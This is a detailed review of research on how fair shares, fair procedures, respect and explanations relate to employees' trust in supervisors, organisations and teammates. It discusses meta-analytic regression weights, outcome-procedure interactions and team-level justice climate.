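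Field evidence has a different weakness. Van den Bos and colleagues evaluated a Dutch government programme in which officials telephoned people who had complained or were about to receive bad news, rather than only writing to them. People who felt that the official had treated them fairly trusted the government more, especially if the decision went against them. But the researchers interviewed people only after the call, and those who already trusted the government may have been more likely to see the official as fair.

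In *The Role of Authority Power in Explaining Procedural Fairness*, Van Dijke, de Cremer and Mayer (2010) provide better evidence that unfair procedures lower trust. Part of this evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in which the experimenter chose the procedure, so people's earlier opinions of the authority can't explain its effect.

This evidence concerns procedures, and there is less evidence on shares. To show that a fair share builds trust, experimenters need to vary the division of money or work, keep the procedure and explanations the same, and measure trust afterwards. Many experiments on unequal shares measure only satisfaction or whether people reject the offer. In some of those that do measure trust, a machine divides the money or work, and it is uncertain whether the results apply to human supervisors.

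### New and settled relationships

Fairness heuristic theory implies that fair treatment should affect trust most at the start of a relationship, and trust should affect perceived fairness more later on. The Helsinki results fit this quite well. Employees rated the heads of their old department in the first survey and a newly formed team of seven a year later. Fairness predicted trust over that first year but not over the second, when the new managers were already familiar. However, the evidence that the effect weakened is only preliminary, and the second-year coefficient of 0.10 is compatible with a small effect.

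Two other results suggest that the change is less clear-cut. The employees Colquitt and Rodell studied had been in their jobs for 11 years on average, and honest explanations still predicted later trust in their supervisors. Holtz's participants had seen only a biography or a profile, and their first impressions already affected how fair they thought the treatment was. Trust and perceived fairness therefore seem to affect each other in new relationships, and fairness can still affect trust in settled ones.

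Over time, the source of people's beliefs about each other may change more than the direction of the effect between fairness and trust. *Diagnosing the locus of trust* (2016) examined how much judgements of trustworthiness depend on the person judging and how much on the person judged. At first, judgements of ability, integrity and benevolence all depended mainly on the person judging. Later, judgements of ability and integrity depended mainly on the person judged, while judgements of benevolence still depended mainly on the person judging.

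So if a new employee thinks the boss is dishonest, that may reflect the employee more than the boss. After a few years, the employee's opinion probably depends more on how the boss behaves. An effect of perceived integrity on fairness ratings would then be less of a bias, because a boss who has kept promises for years is likely to be fair next month too. Whether the boss cares about the employee remains more a matter of opinion and is also harder to see from the outside, since a boss who refuses a pay rise may be looking after the employee's long-term interests or the company's profits.

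First impressions also last to some extent. *The (mostly) robust influence of initial trustworthiness beliefs on subsequent behaviors*, by Campagna, Mislin and colleagues, reports a longitudinal field study and two experiments in which, as the title indicates, early beliefs continued to matter in most cases. But Rachel Campagna, the lead researcher, says in *No second chance to make trusting first impression, or is there?* (2021) that people can still build trust after a bad start, which gives supervisors who make a poor first impression some reason to divide the next bonus fairly.

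Researchers know less about the period between initial and established trust. In work on trust in new leaders, Dirks et al. (2021) noted that earlier studies had examined initial trust but not how it then develops. Long-serving employees, like those in Colquitt and Rodell's survey, can't show that development because they formed their opinions years before the first questionnaire.

### A study that would separate the two directions

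An experiment could test both whether fair shares produce trust and whether trust makes shares seem fair. Each participant sorts 100 records. Half the participants see that a co-worker also sorted 100, and the other half see that a co-worker sorted only 25. An allocator then gives the participant and the co-worker $10 each. Every participant does the same work for the same money, so neither effort nor outcome favourability can explain a difference in trust. Some people think equal shares are fair whatever the contributions, so the experimenters would also need to ask participants how fair the division seemed.

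The participants could then play a trust game, which economists use to measure trust with real money. Each receives another $10 and may send any part of it to the allocator. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the allocator decides how much to return. A participant who sends $8 could end up with anything from $2 to $26, depending on how much the allocator returns, so the amount sent directly measures willingness to be vulnerable. If fair shares build trust, participants whose co-worker sorted 100 records should send more.

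To test the opposite direction, the experimenters would tell other participants how much the allocator had returned in earlier games, then show them all the same ambiguous division. If trust affects perceived fairness, those who heard that the allocator had returned a lot should rate the division as fairer. With about 175 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Running several rounds with the same allocator would show whether either effect changes as people get to know each other.

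A laboratory can't reproduce 11 years with the same boss, so researchers would also need a field experiment. An employer planning a fairer way of assigning shifts could introduce it in some teams before others, in random order. Researchers would survey everyone each week, starting on the first day for new employees. If fairness heuristic theory is right, the new system should raise trust more among newcomers than among people who have worked for the same supervisor for years.

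## Whether fair shares matter once the procedure is fair

An employee who thinks her bonus is too small may still trust the manager who set it if she thinks he counted everyone's work honestly. If most people react this way, fair shares are correlated with trust mainly because they are also correlated with fair procedures. The meta-analytic correlations partly support this. Among employees who rate the procedure as equally fair, those who rate their shares as fairer trust their supervisor hardly any more, though they trust the organisation somewhat more. But these results probably understate the importance of shares, because people judge a procedure partly by the shares it produces.

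### Three rival predictions

Leventhal, who proposed the six criteria for a fair procedure, argued in 1980 that people usually give shares more weight than procedure when they judge overall fairness. In their 2001 review, Colquitt and colleagues call this the distributive dominance model. It implies that fair shares should predict trust better than fair procedures, respect or explanations do. Conlon found some support for the model in 1993. People who had taken a grievance to an appeal board judged the board more by the fairness of its decision than by the fairness of its procedure.

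In their 1993 two-factor model, Paul Sweeney and Dean McFarlin argued that fair shares matter more than fair procedure to people's satisfaction with their own results, such as a pay rise, while procedure matters more to their opinion of the organisation. Trust in an employer should therefore depend mainly on procedure. The model is less clear about trust in a supervisor. McFarlin and Sweeney had earlier grouped opinions of the supervisor with opinions of the organisation, but Colquitt and colleagues treat the model as making no prediction about trust, because trust usually concerns a particular person.

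In the agent-system model, which goes back to Bies and Moag (1986), people judge an organisation by its procedures, but they judge the individual who applies those procedures by how respectfully and honestly that individual treats them. Trust in a supervisor should then depend mostly on interpersonal and informational justice, and fair shares should not be the main influence on trust in either the supervisor or the organisation.

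### The 2001 regression

Separate correlations can't distinguish these models, because employees who think their share is fair usually think the procedure is fair too. Colquitt and colleagues therefore used regression to estimate the weight of each kind of fairness while holding the others constant.

The table shows the weights for trust and for three related judgements.

| Judgement | Distributive | Procedural | Interpersonal | Informational | Variance explained |
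|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.30 | 0.31 | – | 0.21 | 45% |
| Opinion of the supervisor or other decision-maker | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 57% |
| Opinion of management or the system | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 0.44 | 31% |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 0.54 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 39% |

Fair shares and fair procedure predicted trust about equally well. Each explained about 5 per cent of the variance in trust beyond what the other predictors explained, and explanations accounted for another 3 per cent. These results contradict Leventhal, who expected shares to matter most, and the agent-system model, which predicts that explanations matter more than procedure.

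However, the test of the agent-system model was weak, because the review had so little data linking trust to respect or explanations. The model fits better in the row for opinions of the supervisor, where respect and explanations have substantial weights and procedure has almost none. But shares still have as much weight as explanations in that row.

Leventhal's prediction fails as a general rule. Of the eleven outcomes in the review, fair shares had the largest weight for only two: satisfaction with the outcome and withdrawal from the job (absence, quitting or thinking about quitting).

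Interpersonal justice correlated positively with people's opinion of management, so the negative weights in the table don't mean that polite treatment lowers that opinion. The sign changed in the regression because the four kinds of justice overlap so much, which is a reason not to read too much into any single weight.

### What the 2013 correlations imply

In 2013, Colquitt and colleagues published correlations from many more samples but no separate weights for trust in supervisors and in organisations. The weights in this part are therefore calculations from the review's corrected correlations, not results that it reports. With only two predictors, the weight of distributive justice comes from the same formula as in a cross-lagged analysis, and a second formula gives the variance it adds:

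$$b_D = \frac{r_{DT} - r_{PT}\, r_{PD}}{1 - r_{PD}^2} \qquad\qquad \Delta R^2 = b_D^2\,(1 - r_{PD}^2)$$

Here $D$ is distributive justice, $P$ is procedural justice and $T$ is trust. $D$ and $P$ correlated at 0.61 across 184 samples. Trust in the supervisor correlated at 0.45 with $D$ and 0.65 with $P$. When both predict trust, the standardized regression weight of $D$ is (0.45 − 0.65 × 0.61) / (1 − 0.61²), or 0.09. Swapping $D$ and $P$ in the formula gives a weight of 0.60 for $P$. The first two rows of the table give the main results, and the other rows give results for different measures.

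| Fairness of | Relationship measured | Weight of procedure | Weight of shares | Variance added by shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any party | Trust in the supervisor | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.5% |
| Any party | Trust in the organisation | 0.48 | 0.25 | 4% |
| The supervisor | Trust in the supervisor | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| The organisation | Trust in the supervisor | 0.36 | 0.20 | 3% |
| Any party | Leader–member exchange | 0.39 | 0.18 | 2% |

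The weight of 0.09 is much lower than the 0.30 in the 2001 review, mainly because distributive justice correlated more strongly with trust in that review. Replacing the correlation of 0.45 in the formula with the 2001 figure of 0.57 would raise the weight to 0.28.

The 2001 regression also left out scales that mix procedure with respect or explanations. In that review, the mixed scales correlated at 0.77 with distributive justice, compared with 0.34 to 0.57 for scales that measured only procedure. Leaving out the mixed scales reduces the overlap between procedure and shares, so more of the link with trust is left for shares to explain. The regression also held explanations constant, but that would tend to lower the weight of shares, so it can't account for the difference.

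The 2013 weight is still imprecise. The confidence interval around the correlation between distributive justice and trust in the supervisor alone allows any weight from about zero to 0.19. The weight also depends on how strongly ratings of shares and procedure correlate, which varies a lot between studies. Other things equal, shares would have a weight of 0.25 if the two correlated at 0.35, near the bottom of the credibility interval, and no weight if they correlated at 0.69.

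The lower rows of the table suggest that 0.09 may be too low. When both fairness ratings concern the organisation, shares have a weight of 0.20 even for trust in the supervisor. Replacing trust with leader–member exchange, which has less wording in common with justice scales, gives a weight of 0.18. These weights are only approximate because they were all calculated with the same assumed correlation of 0.61 between shares and procedure. Still, procedure has the larger weight in every row.

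### All four kinds of fairness together

Colquitt and colleagues published weights for social exchange quality, the combined measure of trust, commitment, perceived support and leader–member exchange. These weights, shown in the first row of the table, come from a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions at once and allows for error in how each scale measures the underlying relationship. The other two rows show four-predictor regressions for trust alone, calculated from the review's corrected correlations.

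| | Interpersonal | Procedural | Distributive | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange quality | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Trust in the supervisor | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Trust in the organisation | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.21 | −0.02 |

The perceived fairness of shares moderately predicts exchange quality and trust in the organisation, but it does not predict trust in the supervisor. Colquitt and Rodell's survey found something similar: distributive justice did not predict trust four months later once they held the other ratings constant. This may be because employees think the company sets their salaries, so an unfair salary gives them little reason to distrust their boss.

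The agent-system model is only partly right. As it predicts, explanations matter for trust in the supervisor and not for trust in the organisation, but respect seems to matter more for trust in the organisation than for trust in the supervisor. Fewer studies measured respect and explanations, so their weights are less certain than the others.

Fair shares may affect people in ways that a measure of trust misses. In a separate model of employees' moods, distributive justice had the largest weight of the four kinds of justice for negative feelings such as anger (−0.26, against −0.14 for procedural justice). Unfair shares were also related to counterproductive behaviour, and exchange quality mediated almost none of that relationship. For example, an employee who feels underpaid may steal from work without trusting her supervisor any less.

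### Why a small weight can mislead

In the two-predictor calculation, fairness ratings of procedure and shares together explain about 43 per cent of the variance in trust in the supervisor. Of this, 22 points are unique to procedure and only half a point is unique to shares. The remaining 20 points reflect the overlap between the two ratings and could come from either. A regression weight for shares leaves out this overlap, whatever produced it.

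Some of the common part is due to shares if people use them to infer what the procedure was like. Employees rarely see how their manager decides on bonuses. An employee who gets half as much as a colleague who did the same work may reasonably conclude that the manager was biased or careless. The unfair share has then damaged her trust by changing her opinion of the procedure, and a regression that holds that opinion constant excludes most of this effect.

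Viswesvaran and Ones (2002), in *Examining the Construct of Organizational Justice*, considered procedural justice as a mediator, a step through which fair shares affect employees' attitudes and behaviour. In their meta-analysis, distributive and procedural justice correlated at 0.66 across 16 samples with 4,696 people.

In the 2013 correlations, the estimated effect of fair shares on trust in the supervisor depends heavily on the direction of causation between fair shares and fair procedures. If fair shares make procedures seem fair, shares have a direct effect of 0.09 and an effect through procedure of 0.61 × 0.60, or about 0.36. The total is 0.45, the whole of the original correlation. If fair procedures instead make shares seem fair, the effect of shares is only the direct 0.09. Both accounts fit the three correlations perfectly.

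Some evidence suggests that people infer how fair a procedure was from its outcome. In the 2001 review, distributive justice alone explained 33 per cent of the variance in how fair people thought a procedure was. Voice, Leventhal's criteria, respect and explanations together added another 24 per cent. People could also have inferred the fairness of the outcome from the procedure, but experiments can rule this out. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, describe an experiment that Allan Lind and Robin Lissak published in 1985, in which 120 students played defendants in a simulated trial. Half knew that the judge and the opposing lawyer were friends. Students who won liked the procedure more than students who lost, especially when the judge had the improper friendship. Winners and losers had gone through the same procedure, so the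 verdict must have changed their view of it, although a favourable verdict isn't the same as a fair share.

Procedures and shares can also be hard to tell apart. Russell Cropanzano and Maureen Ambrose argued that the same event may be a procedure in one context and an outcome in another. If a company reforms its appraisals to give employees more say, the extra say is part of the appraisal procedure, but employees may also regard it as a fair outcome of the reform.

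The weight of 0.09 describes employees who still think the procedure was fair, and a careless division of a bonus may change their minds about that. A manager therefore shouldn't conclude from the weight that consulting everyone first will make up for it.

### Bad outcomes and unfair procedures

The regressions above also assume that shares matter equally whether the procedure is fair or not. Brockner and Wiesenfeld challenged this assumption in a review of 45 samples of people reacting to decisions at work, in legal disputes and in laboratories. Usually, the outcome made less difference to people who thought the procedure was fair, and a fair procedure made more difference to people who got a bad outcome. People reacted worst when the outcome was bad and the procedure was unfair.

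Statisticians call this an interaction, and express it by adding a product to the regression:

$$T = b_P P + b_O O + b_{PO}\, P O$$

$P$ is how fair the procedure was and $O$ is how good the outcome was, both in standard deviations from the average. The effect of the outcome on trust is $b_O + b_{PO} P$. If $b_O$ is 0.25 and $b_{PO}$ is −0.15, the effect is 0.40 when the procedure is one standard deviation less fair than average and 0.10 when it is one standard deviation fairer. A regression without the product $PO$ would give an effect close to 0.25 however fair the procedure was, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld warn that leaving the product out may also distort the other weights.

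The clearest example for trust comes from a 1994 study by John Schaubroeck and two colleagues of 173 salaried employees at a manufacturing plant that had frozen pay for a year. Some attended workshops where they learned that senior managers had tried to take employees' concerns into account and had applied the freeze impartially. Among these employees, those who suffered most financially trusted management about as much as those who suffered least. In the comparison group, which had no such workshop, those who suffered more trusted management less. The workshops covered impartiality, consultation and explanations together, so the study can't show which of them protected trust.

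Other studies in the review found the same pattern for trust. Among 220 accounting professors, an unfavourable appraisal did less damage to trust in the head of department if the professor had had a say in it. In an experiment, 44 business students played investors who advised the owner of a business. Whether the owner took their advice had less effect on their trust if the owner gave them prompt reports on how the business was doing. An experiment with 20 teams of managers is less informative, because the teams differed in how much they trusted their leaders before it began.

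Most of these studies varied how good the outcome was for the person, not how fair it was. Brockner and Wiesenfeld treat the two as nearly interchangeable because they usually go together and interact with procedural fairness in the same way. The distinction still matters, since an equal pay freeze can be painful and fair. The best evidence about unfair shares concerns reactions other than trust. In a 1993 study, Greenberg paid students either fairly or too little for clerical work and then gave them a chance to steal. Underpaid students stole most when the experimenter gave poor information about the basis for the pay or showed little concern for them. In McFarlin and Sweeney's survey of 675 bank employees, unfair rewards were more closely related to low commitment and a poor opinion of the supervisor when employees also thought the procedures were unfair.

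### How reliable the interaction is

Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average size for the interaction. They thought a meta-analysis was inappropriate because the studies measured so many different reactions, from trust and satisfaction to theft and job performance. Their main table lists only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one important measure. They mention several other studies that found none, and a few in which the outcome mattered more when the procedure was fair.

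Some studies in the table offer only partial support. For example, in a survey of 79 employees whose supervisors had disciplined them, only 5 of 18 possible interactions were significant. The number of supporting samples therefore shows that the pattern is common, but not how large it is or how often researchers fail to find it.

The limits of the rating scales don't seem to explain the pattern. If people with good outcomes already give nearly the highest rating, a fair procedure can't raise it much further. In a 1978 experiment by Stephen LaTour, one group with a good outcome and an unfair procedure averaged 8.83 on a 9-point scale. But on another measure there, the corresponding average was 5.25, which left plenty of room, and the interaction still appeared. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found few ratings near the top of the scale in the other studies. The pattern has also appeared in German,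 Dutch and Hong Kong samples, so it isn't limited to the United States.

The pattern also depends on what people learn first, as fairness heuristic theory implies. In Dutch experiments from 1995, students who first heard that they had succeeded reacted no differently when they later learned that the selection or grading procedure was inaccurate. Employees who see a satisfactory bonus on their payslip may likewise care little how their manager calculated it.

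### The part trust plays

Fair procedure may soften a bad outcome because it gives people reason to expect better ones later. An employee who has seen her company handle a pay freeze honestly can hope that it will treat her well when business improves. On this explanation, trust makes the bad outcome tolerable. *When trust matters* (Brockner, Siegel and colleagues, 1997) tested part of this explanation in three field studies in very different settings. Employees who trusted the authorities were more likely to support them, and the link was stronger when the authorities' decisions had unfavourable results. Trust thus softens the effect of a bad outcome much as fair procedure does.

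These studies don't show that fair procedure works only through trust. They used trust to predict support for authorities, so they also don't show how fair or unfair shares change trust itself. The hope of better outcomes can't explain the interaction in a laboratory experiment, where students expect never to deal with the experimenter again. The broader account Brockner and Wiesenfeld suggest is that people expect fair procedures and good outcomes, and look for an explanation when either is missing. Someone who loses a promotion has more reason to examine how the manager decided than someone who wins it.

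Robert Folger's explanation is that people resent an outcome if they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure gives them no good reason for what they got. A fair procedure makes the better outcome harder to imagine. His explanation would fit an unfairly small bonus well, because a colleague's larger one makes the better outcome obvious.

*Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors of Job Loss* (1994) shows how strongly a fair procedure can cushion a bad outcome. It reports three studies, of people who had lost their jobs, people who had kept theirs, and people who knew they would soon have to leave. In all three groups, those who thought the procedure was unfair reacted worse the more the layoffs hurt them. Among those who thought it was fair, the severity of the outcome made no measurable difference to how they reacted.

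A fair procedure can make people think less of themselves when the outcome is bad. In *High procedural fairness*, Brockner notes that the interaction between procedure and outcome takes a different form in a few studies where people evaluated themselves instead of the decision-maker. In one experiment, students received good or bad results on a test of their managerial potential. The results affected their self-esteem more when they believed the test was fair, presumably because they couldn't blame a bad result on the procedure. An employee who loses a promotion in a fair competition may therefore still trust her manager but start to doubt her own ability.

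## Whether the link holds inside teams

The pooled correlations describe employees judging a supervisor or an employer, but an unfair division of work or credit may also affect how teammates feel about one another. Employees who think their supervisor divides work fairly seem to trust their coworkers somewhat more. However, this link looks weaker than the one with trust in the supervisor, and some researchers haven't found it. There is even less evidence on teams whose members divide work or credit among themselves.

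### Three kinds of trust

On the hospital ward from the earlier example, Ruth draws up the roster, giving Ana the weekday mornings and Ben the nights. The meta-analyses of supervisors cover Ben's trust in Ruth, the allocator. His trust in Ana is separate, because she didn't draw up the roster. He may suspect her of asking for the mornings behind his back, or he may blame only Ruth and still trust Ana with a patient. Whether he trusts Ana would also be an open question if a robot had assigned the shifts. Researchers usually measure the ward's overall level of trust by averaging the nurses' ratings, but the average is a poor measure unless the nurses roughly agree.

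Studies of "team trust" may concern any of these. Costa, Fulmer and Anderson (2018), in *Trust in work teams*, summarised 125 empirical studies, research papers and meta-analyses, and treated trust as existing both in individual members and in the team as a whole. *Measuring team trust*, a review of questionnaires, counted 46 different measures.

### Why individuals and teams can differ

A correlation across individuals need not hold across teams. Suppose three nurses on each of three wards rate, from 1 to 5, how fair their roster is and how much they trust their colleagues.

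| Ward | Fairness ratings | Trust ratings | Average fairness | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| East | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| South | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 |

On every ward, a nurse who rates the roster one point fairer also trusts her colleagues one point more, so the correlation within wards is 1. But the ward with the least fair roster has the most trust, perhaps because complaining about the supervisor has brought the nurses together, and the correlation across ward averages is −1. A researcher who analysed all nine nurses together would find a correlation of 0.

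The three correlations are related as follows:

$$r = \sqrt{s_F\, s_T}\; r_B + \sqrt{(1-s_F)(1-s_T)}\; r_W$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, $r_B$ the correlation across team averages and $r_W$ the correlation within teams. $s_F$ and $s_T$ are the shares of the variance in fairness and trust that lie between teams. In the example, both shares are one half, so $r = 0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 1 = 0$.

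In real teams, most of the variance usually lies between members of the same team. Seppälä, Lipponen and Pirttilä-Backman (2012), in *Leader Fairness and Employees' Trust in Coworkers*, surveyed 176 employees in 30 work groups at a restaurant chain and a social service provider. They estimated that only about 15 per cent of the variance in trust in coworkers lay between groups. Across individuals, trust in coworkers had a correlation of 0.22 with the perceived fairness of the supervisor's division of work. If 15 per cent of the variance in fairness also lay between groups, that figure could result from a correlation of 0.26 within groups and none between them, or from 0.15 within groups and 0.62 between them. Surveys of individuals therefore provide very little evidence about whether fairly treated teams are also more trusting.

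The 15 per cent also limits how well a few members can represent their team. With six respondents per group, the averages would have a reliability of only about 0.52, so much of the difference between two groups' averages would depend on which people happened to be in them.

### Justice climate and team trust

Justice climate is a team's shared perception of how fairly the team is treated, usually by its leader or employer. *Fairness at the Collective Level*, a 2012 meta-analysis of 38 studies, found a correlation of 0.40 between a unit's justice climate and its effectiveness. Distributive climate was most strongly linked with performance, such as productivity and customer satisfaction. Interactional climate was most strongly linked with how members worked together, including the unit's cohesion and how much members helped beyond their duties.

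These results don't show that fair shares make units productive, because a productive unit may win larger bonuses, which its members may then find fair. It is also unclear how a justice climate would produce its effects. Mayer and Kuenzi (2010), in *Exploring the "black box" of justice climate*, proposed several mechanisms but had no new data to test them. Trust between members is one plausible mechanism, since people who trust their colleagues have less reason to guard their own work.

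The size of the correlation also depends on the wording of the questions. Researchers can ask nurses whether their own shifts are fair (direct consensus) or whether the ward's shifts are fair (referent-shift consensus), then average the answers. *Change the Referent* (Wallace, Christian and Eissa, 2016), a meta-analysis of team climates in general, found that referent-shift measures predicted job performance and customer service better, while direct measures predicted job attitudes better. Trust is closer to an attitude than to performance, so researchers might find a stronger link between justice climate and trust if they asked members about their own treatment.

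De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie (2016), in *Trust and Team Performance*, combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found a correlation of 0.30 between trust within a team and the team's performance. The link remained when they controlled for trust in the team's leader, so it does not merely reflect that trust. It also remained when they controlled for past performance, which makes it less likely that team members trust each other only because the team has done well. The strength of the link depended on how much members needed each other's work and how far they differed in skill and authority.

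In a later meta-analysis, *Trust and performance in business teams*, Morrissette (2020) objects that De Jong and colleagues treated teams, firms, districts and schools as equivalent. The later analysis covered only business teams, with 55 studies and 3,671 teams, and still found a large, positive link between trust and performance.

It is tempting to join the two results and conclude that fair treatment makes teams trusting and that trust makes them effective. But neither meta-analysis estimates the correlation between justice climate and trust, and the two published correlations hardly restrict it. If $F$ is justice climate, $T$ is trust and $P$ is performance, the correlation between $F$ and $T$ must lie within

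$$r_{FP}\,r_{TP} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{FP}^2)(1-r_{TP}^2)}$$

With correlations of 0.40 and 0.30, this range runs from −0.75 to 0.99. A strongly negative correlation is unlikely for other reasons, but these two figures don't rule it out.

### From a fair leader to trusting teammates

An early experiment with existing management teams shows that fair procedure builds trust in the leader. Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995), in *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams*, examined whether the leader considered members' input and how much that input influenced the decision. Both affected how fair members thought the procedure was, and in turn their commitment to the decision, their attachment to the group and their trust in the leader. Perceived fairness explained only part of these effects, so consulting people may also build trust in some other way, for example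 by leading to decisions they like better.

This experiment measured attachment to the group, although later writers sometimes cite it as evidence about trust between coworkers. Someone can feel warmly towards teammates without trusting each of them. A manager, for example, can enjoy belonging to a team and still not trust a particular colleague with a budget. The experiment also concerned procedure rather than who received what.

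Surveys that ask about coworkers directly have had mixed results. In *Employee justice perceptions and coworker relationships*, Forret and Love (2008) surveyed 264 employees of six small companies in the American Midwest. Employees who thought rewards, procedures and their supervisor's treatment of them were fair also reported more trust in coworkers and better morale. Den Hartog (2003) found no such associations. Forret and Love's respondents answered all the questions in one survey, so mood and answering habits could account for some of the link.

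The survey by Seppälä and colleagues is the most useful on allocation because its distributive questions were about work, such as whether the supervisor divided tasks fairly among employees doing similar jobs. Perceived fairness had a correlation of 0.22 with trust in coworkers, or 0.27 after correction for unreliability. The 2013 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.45 with trust in the supervisor. At 0.27, an employee with an above-median fairness rating has a 59 per cent chance of having above-median trust in coworkers; at 0.45, the equivalent chance for trust in the supervisor is 65 per cent. The survey's estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.22 of about 0.07 to 0.36, even without accounting for the grouping of employees into teams.

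Seppälä and colleagues expected the effect to depend on how typical the supervisor was of the group. A supervisor who shares the group's background and values seems to speak for everyone, so an unfair share from her suggests that the whole group thinks little of the recipient. An unfair share from an outsider does not suggest this. The results fitted the prediction. When the supervisor was one standard deviation more typical than average, each additional standard deviation of distributive fairness was associated with 0.25 points more trust in coworkers on a five-point scale. When the supervisor was one standard deviation less typical than average, the difference was only 0.03 points and could easily have been due to chance.

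They also report that no kind of fairness had a significant effect for supervisors in general. This is weak evidence against an effect of distributive fairness, because their model held the other two kinds of fairness constant, which left little for distributive fairness to explain. When they allowed the effect to vary with typicality, distributive fairness had a significant estimated effect of 0.14 points under an average supervisor. They acknowledge that the direction of cause is also open, since an employee who distrusts her coworkers may be harsher in judging a supervisor who resembles them.

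Fairness might also affect trust by changing how colleagues work together. *Trust and Respect at Work* reports a study that surveyed 354 high school teachers twice. Teachers who thought the principal's decisions and procedures were fair trusted their colleagues more, and this link was mediated by how much the staff talked about work and felt jointly responsible for it. Teachers' politeness to one another also affected trust between them, but the principal's politeness did not. So a principal who gives one teacher all the difficult classes may damage trust among the staff by discouraging cooperation, even if nobody blames a colleague for it.

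A leader's decisions can also reveal whom the leader trusts. In a 2008 study that Seppälä and colleagues describe, Dora Lau and Robert Liden found that employees trusted coworkers whom the leader trusted, whether or not they themselves trusted the leader. Ben might therefore take Ana's good shifts as a sign that she is reliable, and trust her more even if he thought the roster was unfair.

### Fairness between teammates

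In some teams nobody has formal authority over the others, and members decide among themselves who does what. The allocator is then a teammate, so trust in the allocator and trust between members become the same thing.

Peer justice is the fairness with which coworkers treat one another. According to Molina, Moliner and colleagues, research on justice climate had concentrated on how an authority outside the group treats its members and neglected how members treat each other. Russell Cropanzano and two colleagues named fairness between members "intra-unit justice" in 2007, and Cropanzano, Li and Benson renamed it peer justice in 2011. They argued that fair treatment improves communication, coordination and mutual support, which then improve performance and helpfulness. Data from teams of business students on a semester-long project generally supported the argument. Mutual support is close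 to trust in practice, but someone can support a teammate out of duty rather than trust.

This early work measured procedural and interpersonal fairness but not the fairness of members' shares. Adamović (2014), in *Organizational Justice and Cultural Values in Teams*, pointed out that self-managed teams distribute tasks, workload, responsibility and praise, and sometimes take part in appraisals and promotion decisions. He therefore defined peer distributive justice as how fair members consider what their teammates allocate to them. In a longitudinal study of 448 members of self-managed teams, peer distributive justice affected task performance more strongly among individualistic members, who define themselves more by their own characteristics than by the group's.

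Adamović also warned that team averages can hide unfair treatment of one member. A team whose four members rate the division of work 4, 4, 4 and 4 has the same average as one whose members rate it 5, 5, 5 and 1, but the second team may have given its worst jobs to one person. Its average trust might also look high, even if that person trusts nobody.

Colquitt, Zapata-Phelan and Roberson (2005), in *Justice in Teams*, reviewed almost 30 studies and concluded that how fairly specific teammates are treated can affect a member's own reactions, apart from any effect of how the team as a whole is treated. For example, a nurse with a good roster might trust colleagues less after watching them leave another nurse with the night shifts.

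More recent studies follow the same people over time. Estreder, Álvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Peer Justice and the Individual*, asked 100 employees of a luxury tourist resort to answer a questionnaire on ten consecutive working days. About 70 per cent of the variance in peer justice was between days for the same employee, so peer justice should not be treated as a fixed property of a team. On days when coworkers treated them more fairly, employees were more satisfied with their jobs, performed better and helped their coworkers more. These effects remained after accounting for how their supervisor treated them that day.

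Helping a coworker is evidence of goodwill, but the diary study has no result for trust. Martin and Zyphur's weekly surveys of student teams come closer, but they measured inclusion instead of trust.

### Partners and authorities

Relations between organisations offer a rough way to compare trust in equals with trust in superiors. Ford and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Affecting Trust Among Natural Resources Stakeholders, Partners, and Strategic Alliance Members*, combined 172 samples from 147 studies, mostly in management and marketing. In a vertical relationship, one side depends heavily on the other, as hunters depend on the wildlife agency that sets their quotas. In a horizontal relationship, such as an alliance between two agencies, each side depends on the other. The corrected correlation between fairness and trust was 0.58 in vertical relationships and 0.37 in horizontal ones, a statistically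 significant difference.

Fairness heuristic theory predicts a gap of this kind, because people have more to fear from a party with power over them. If the same ratio held inside companies, the correlation of 0.45 between distributive justice and trust in a supervisor would correspond to one of about 0.29 for trust in a teammate. This is only an analogy, because Ford and colleagues excluded studies of employees' trust in their managers or coworkers, and they combined fair shares, fair procedure and reciprocity in one category.

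Their figures for fairness are also hard to reconcile. The overall correlation is 0.27, which is lower than the figures for both partners and authorities, when it should lie between them. They also write in the results section that fairness is more closely linked with trust in an individual than in an organisation, but they report correlations of 0.23 for individuals and 0.56 for organisations. In the discussion they state the opposite, which agrees with the numbers. The gap between partners and authorities is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

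### Equal or proportional shares

The best rule for dividing rewards may depend on what a team wants. Morton Deutsch argued in 1975 that groups tend to favour equity when their main goal is productivity and equality when their main goal is good relations. Equity gives the most to the people who contribute most, so everyone has a reason to contribute more, but it also ranks the members. In the earlier example of a 900 bonus, Ana gets 500 under the equity rule and Carla gets 100. Carla may accept the arithmetic and still feel that her teammates value her less. Equal shares of 300 would avoid this, but Ana might work fewer hours next time.

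The evidence on productivity mostly supports Deutsch. Garbers and Konradt (2014) combined 146 studies of financial incentives, covering 31,861 people. Team-based rewards raised performance by 0.45 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.32 for individual incentives. The effect of team-based rewards was larger when the team divided them equitably. The link between distributive climate and unit productivity also fits his argument, since most distributive justice scales measure whether people think rewards match contributions.

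Wood, Leoni and Ladley (2023) reviewed studies that compared individual performance pay with collective schemes, such as team bonuses and profit-sharing. Collective schemes, alone or combined with individual pay, did better in 61 per cent of the studies, and individual pay alone never did better. This is compatible with Garbers and Konradt's results, because a company can reward the whole team and still divide the bonus according to contributions.

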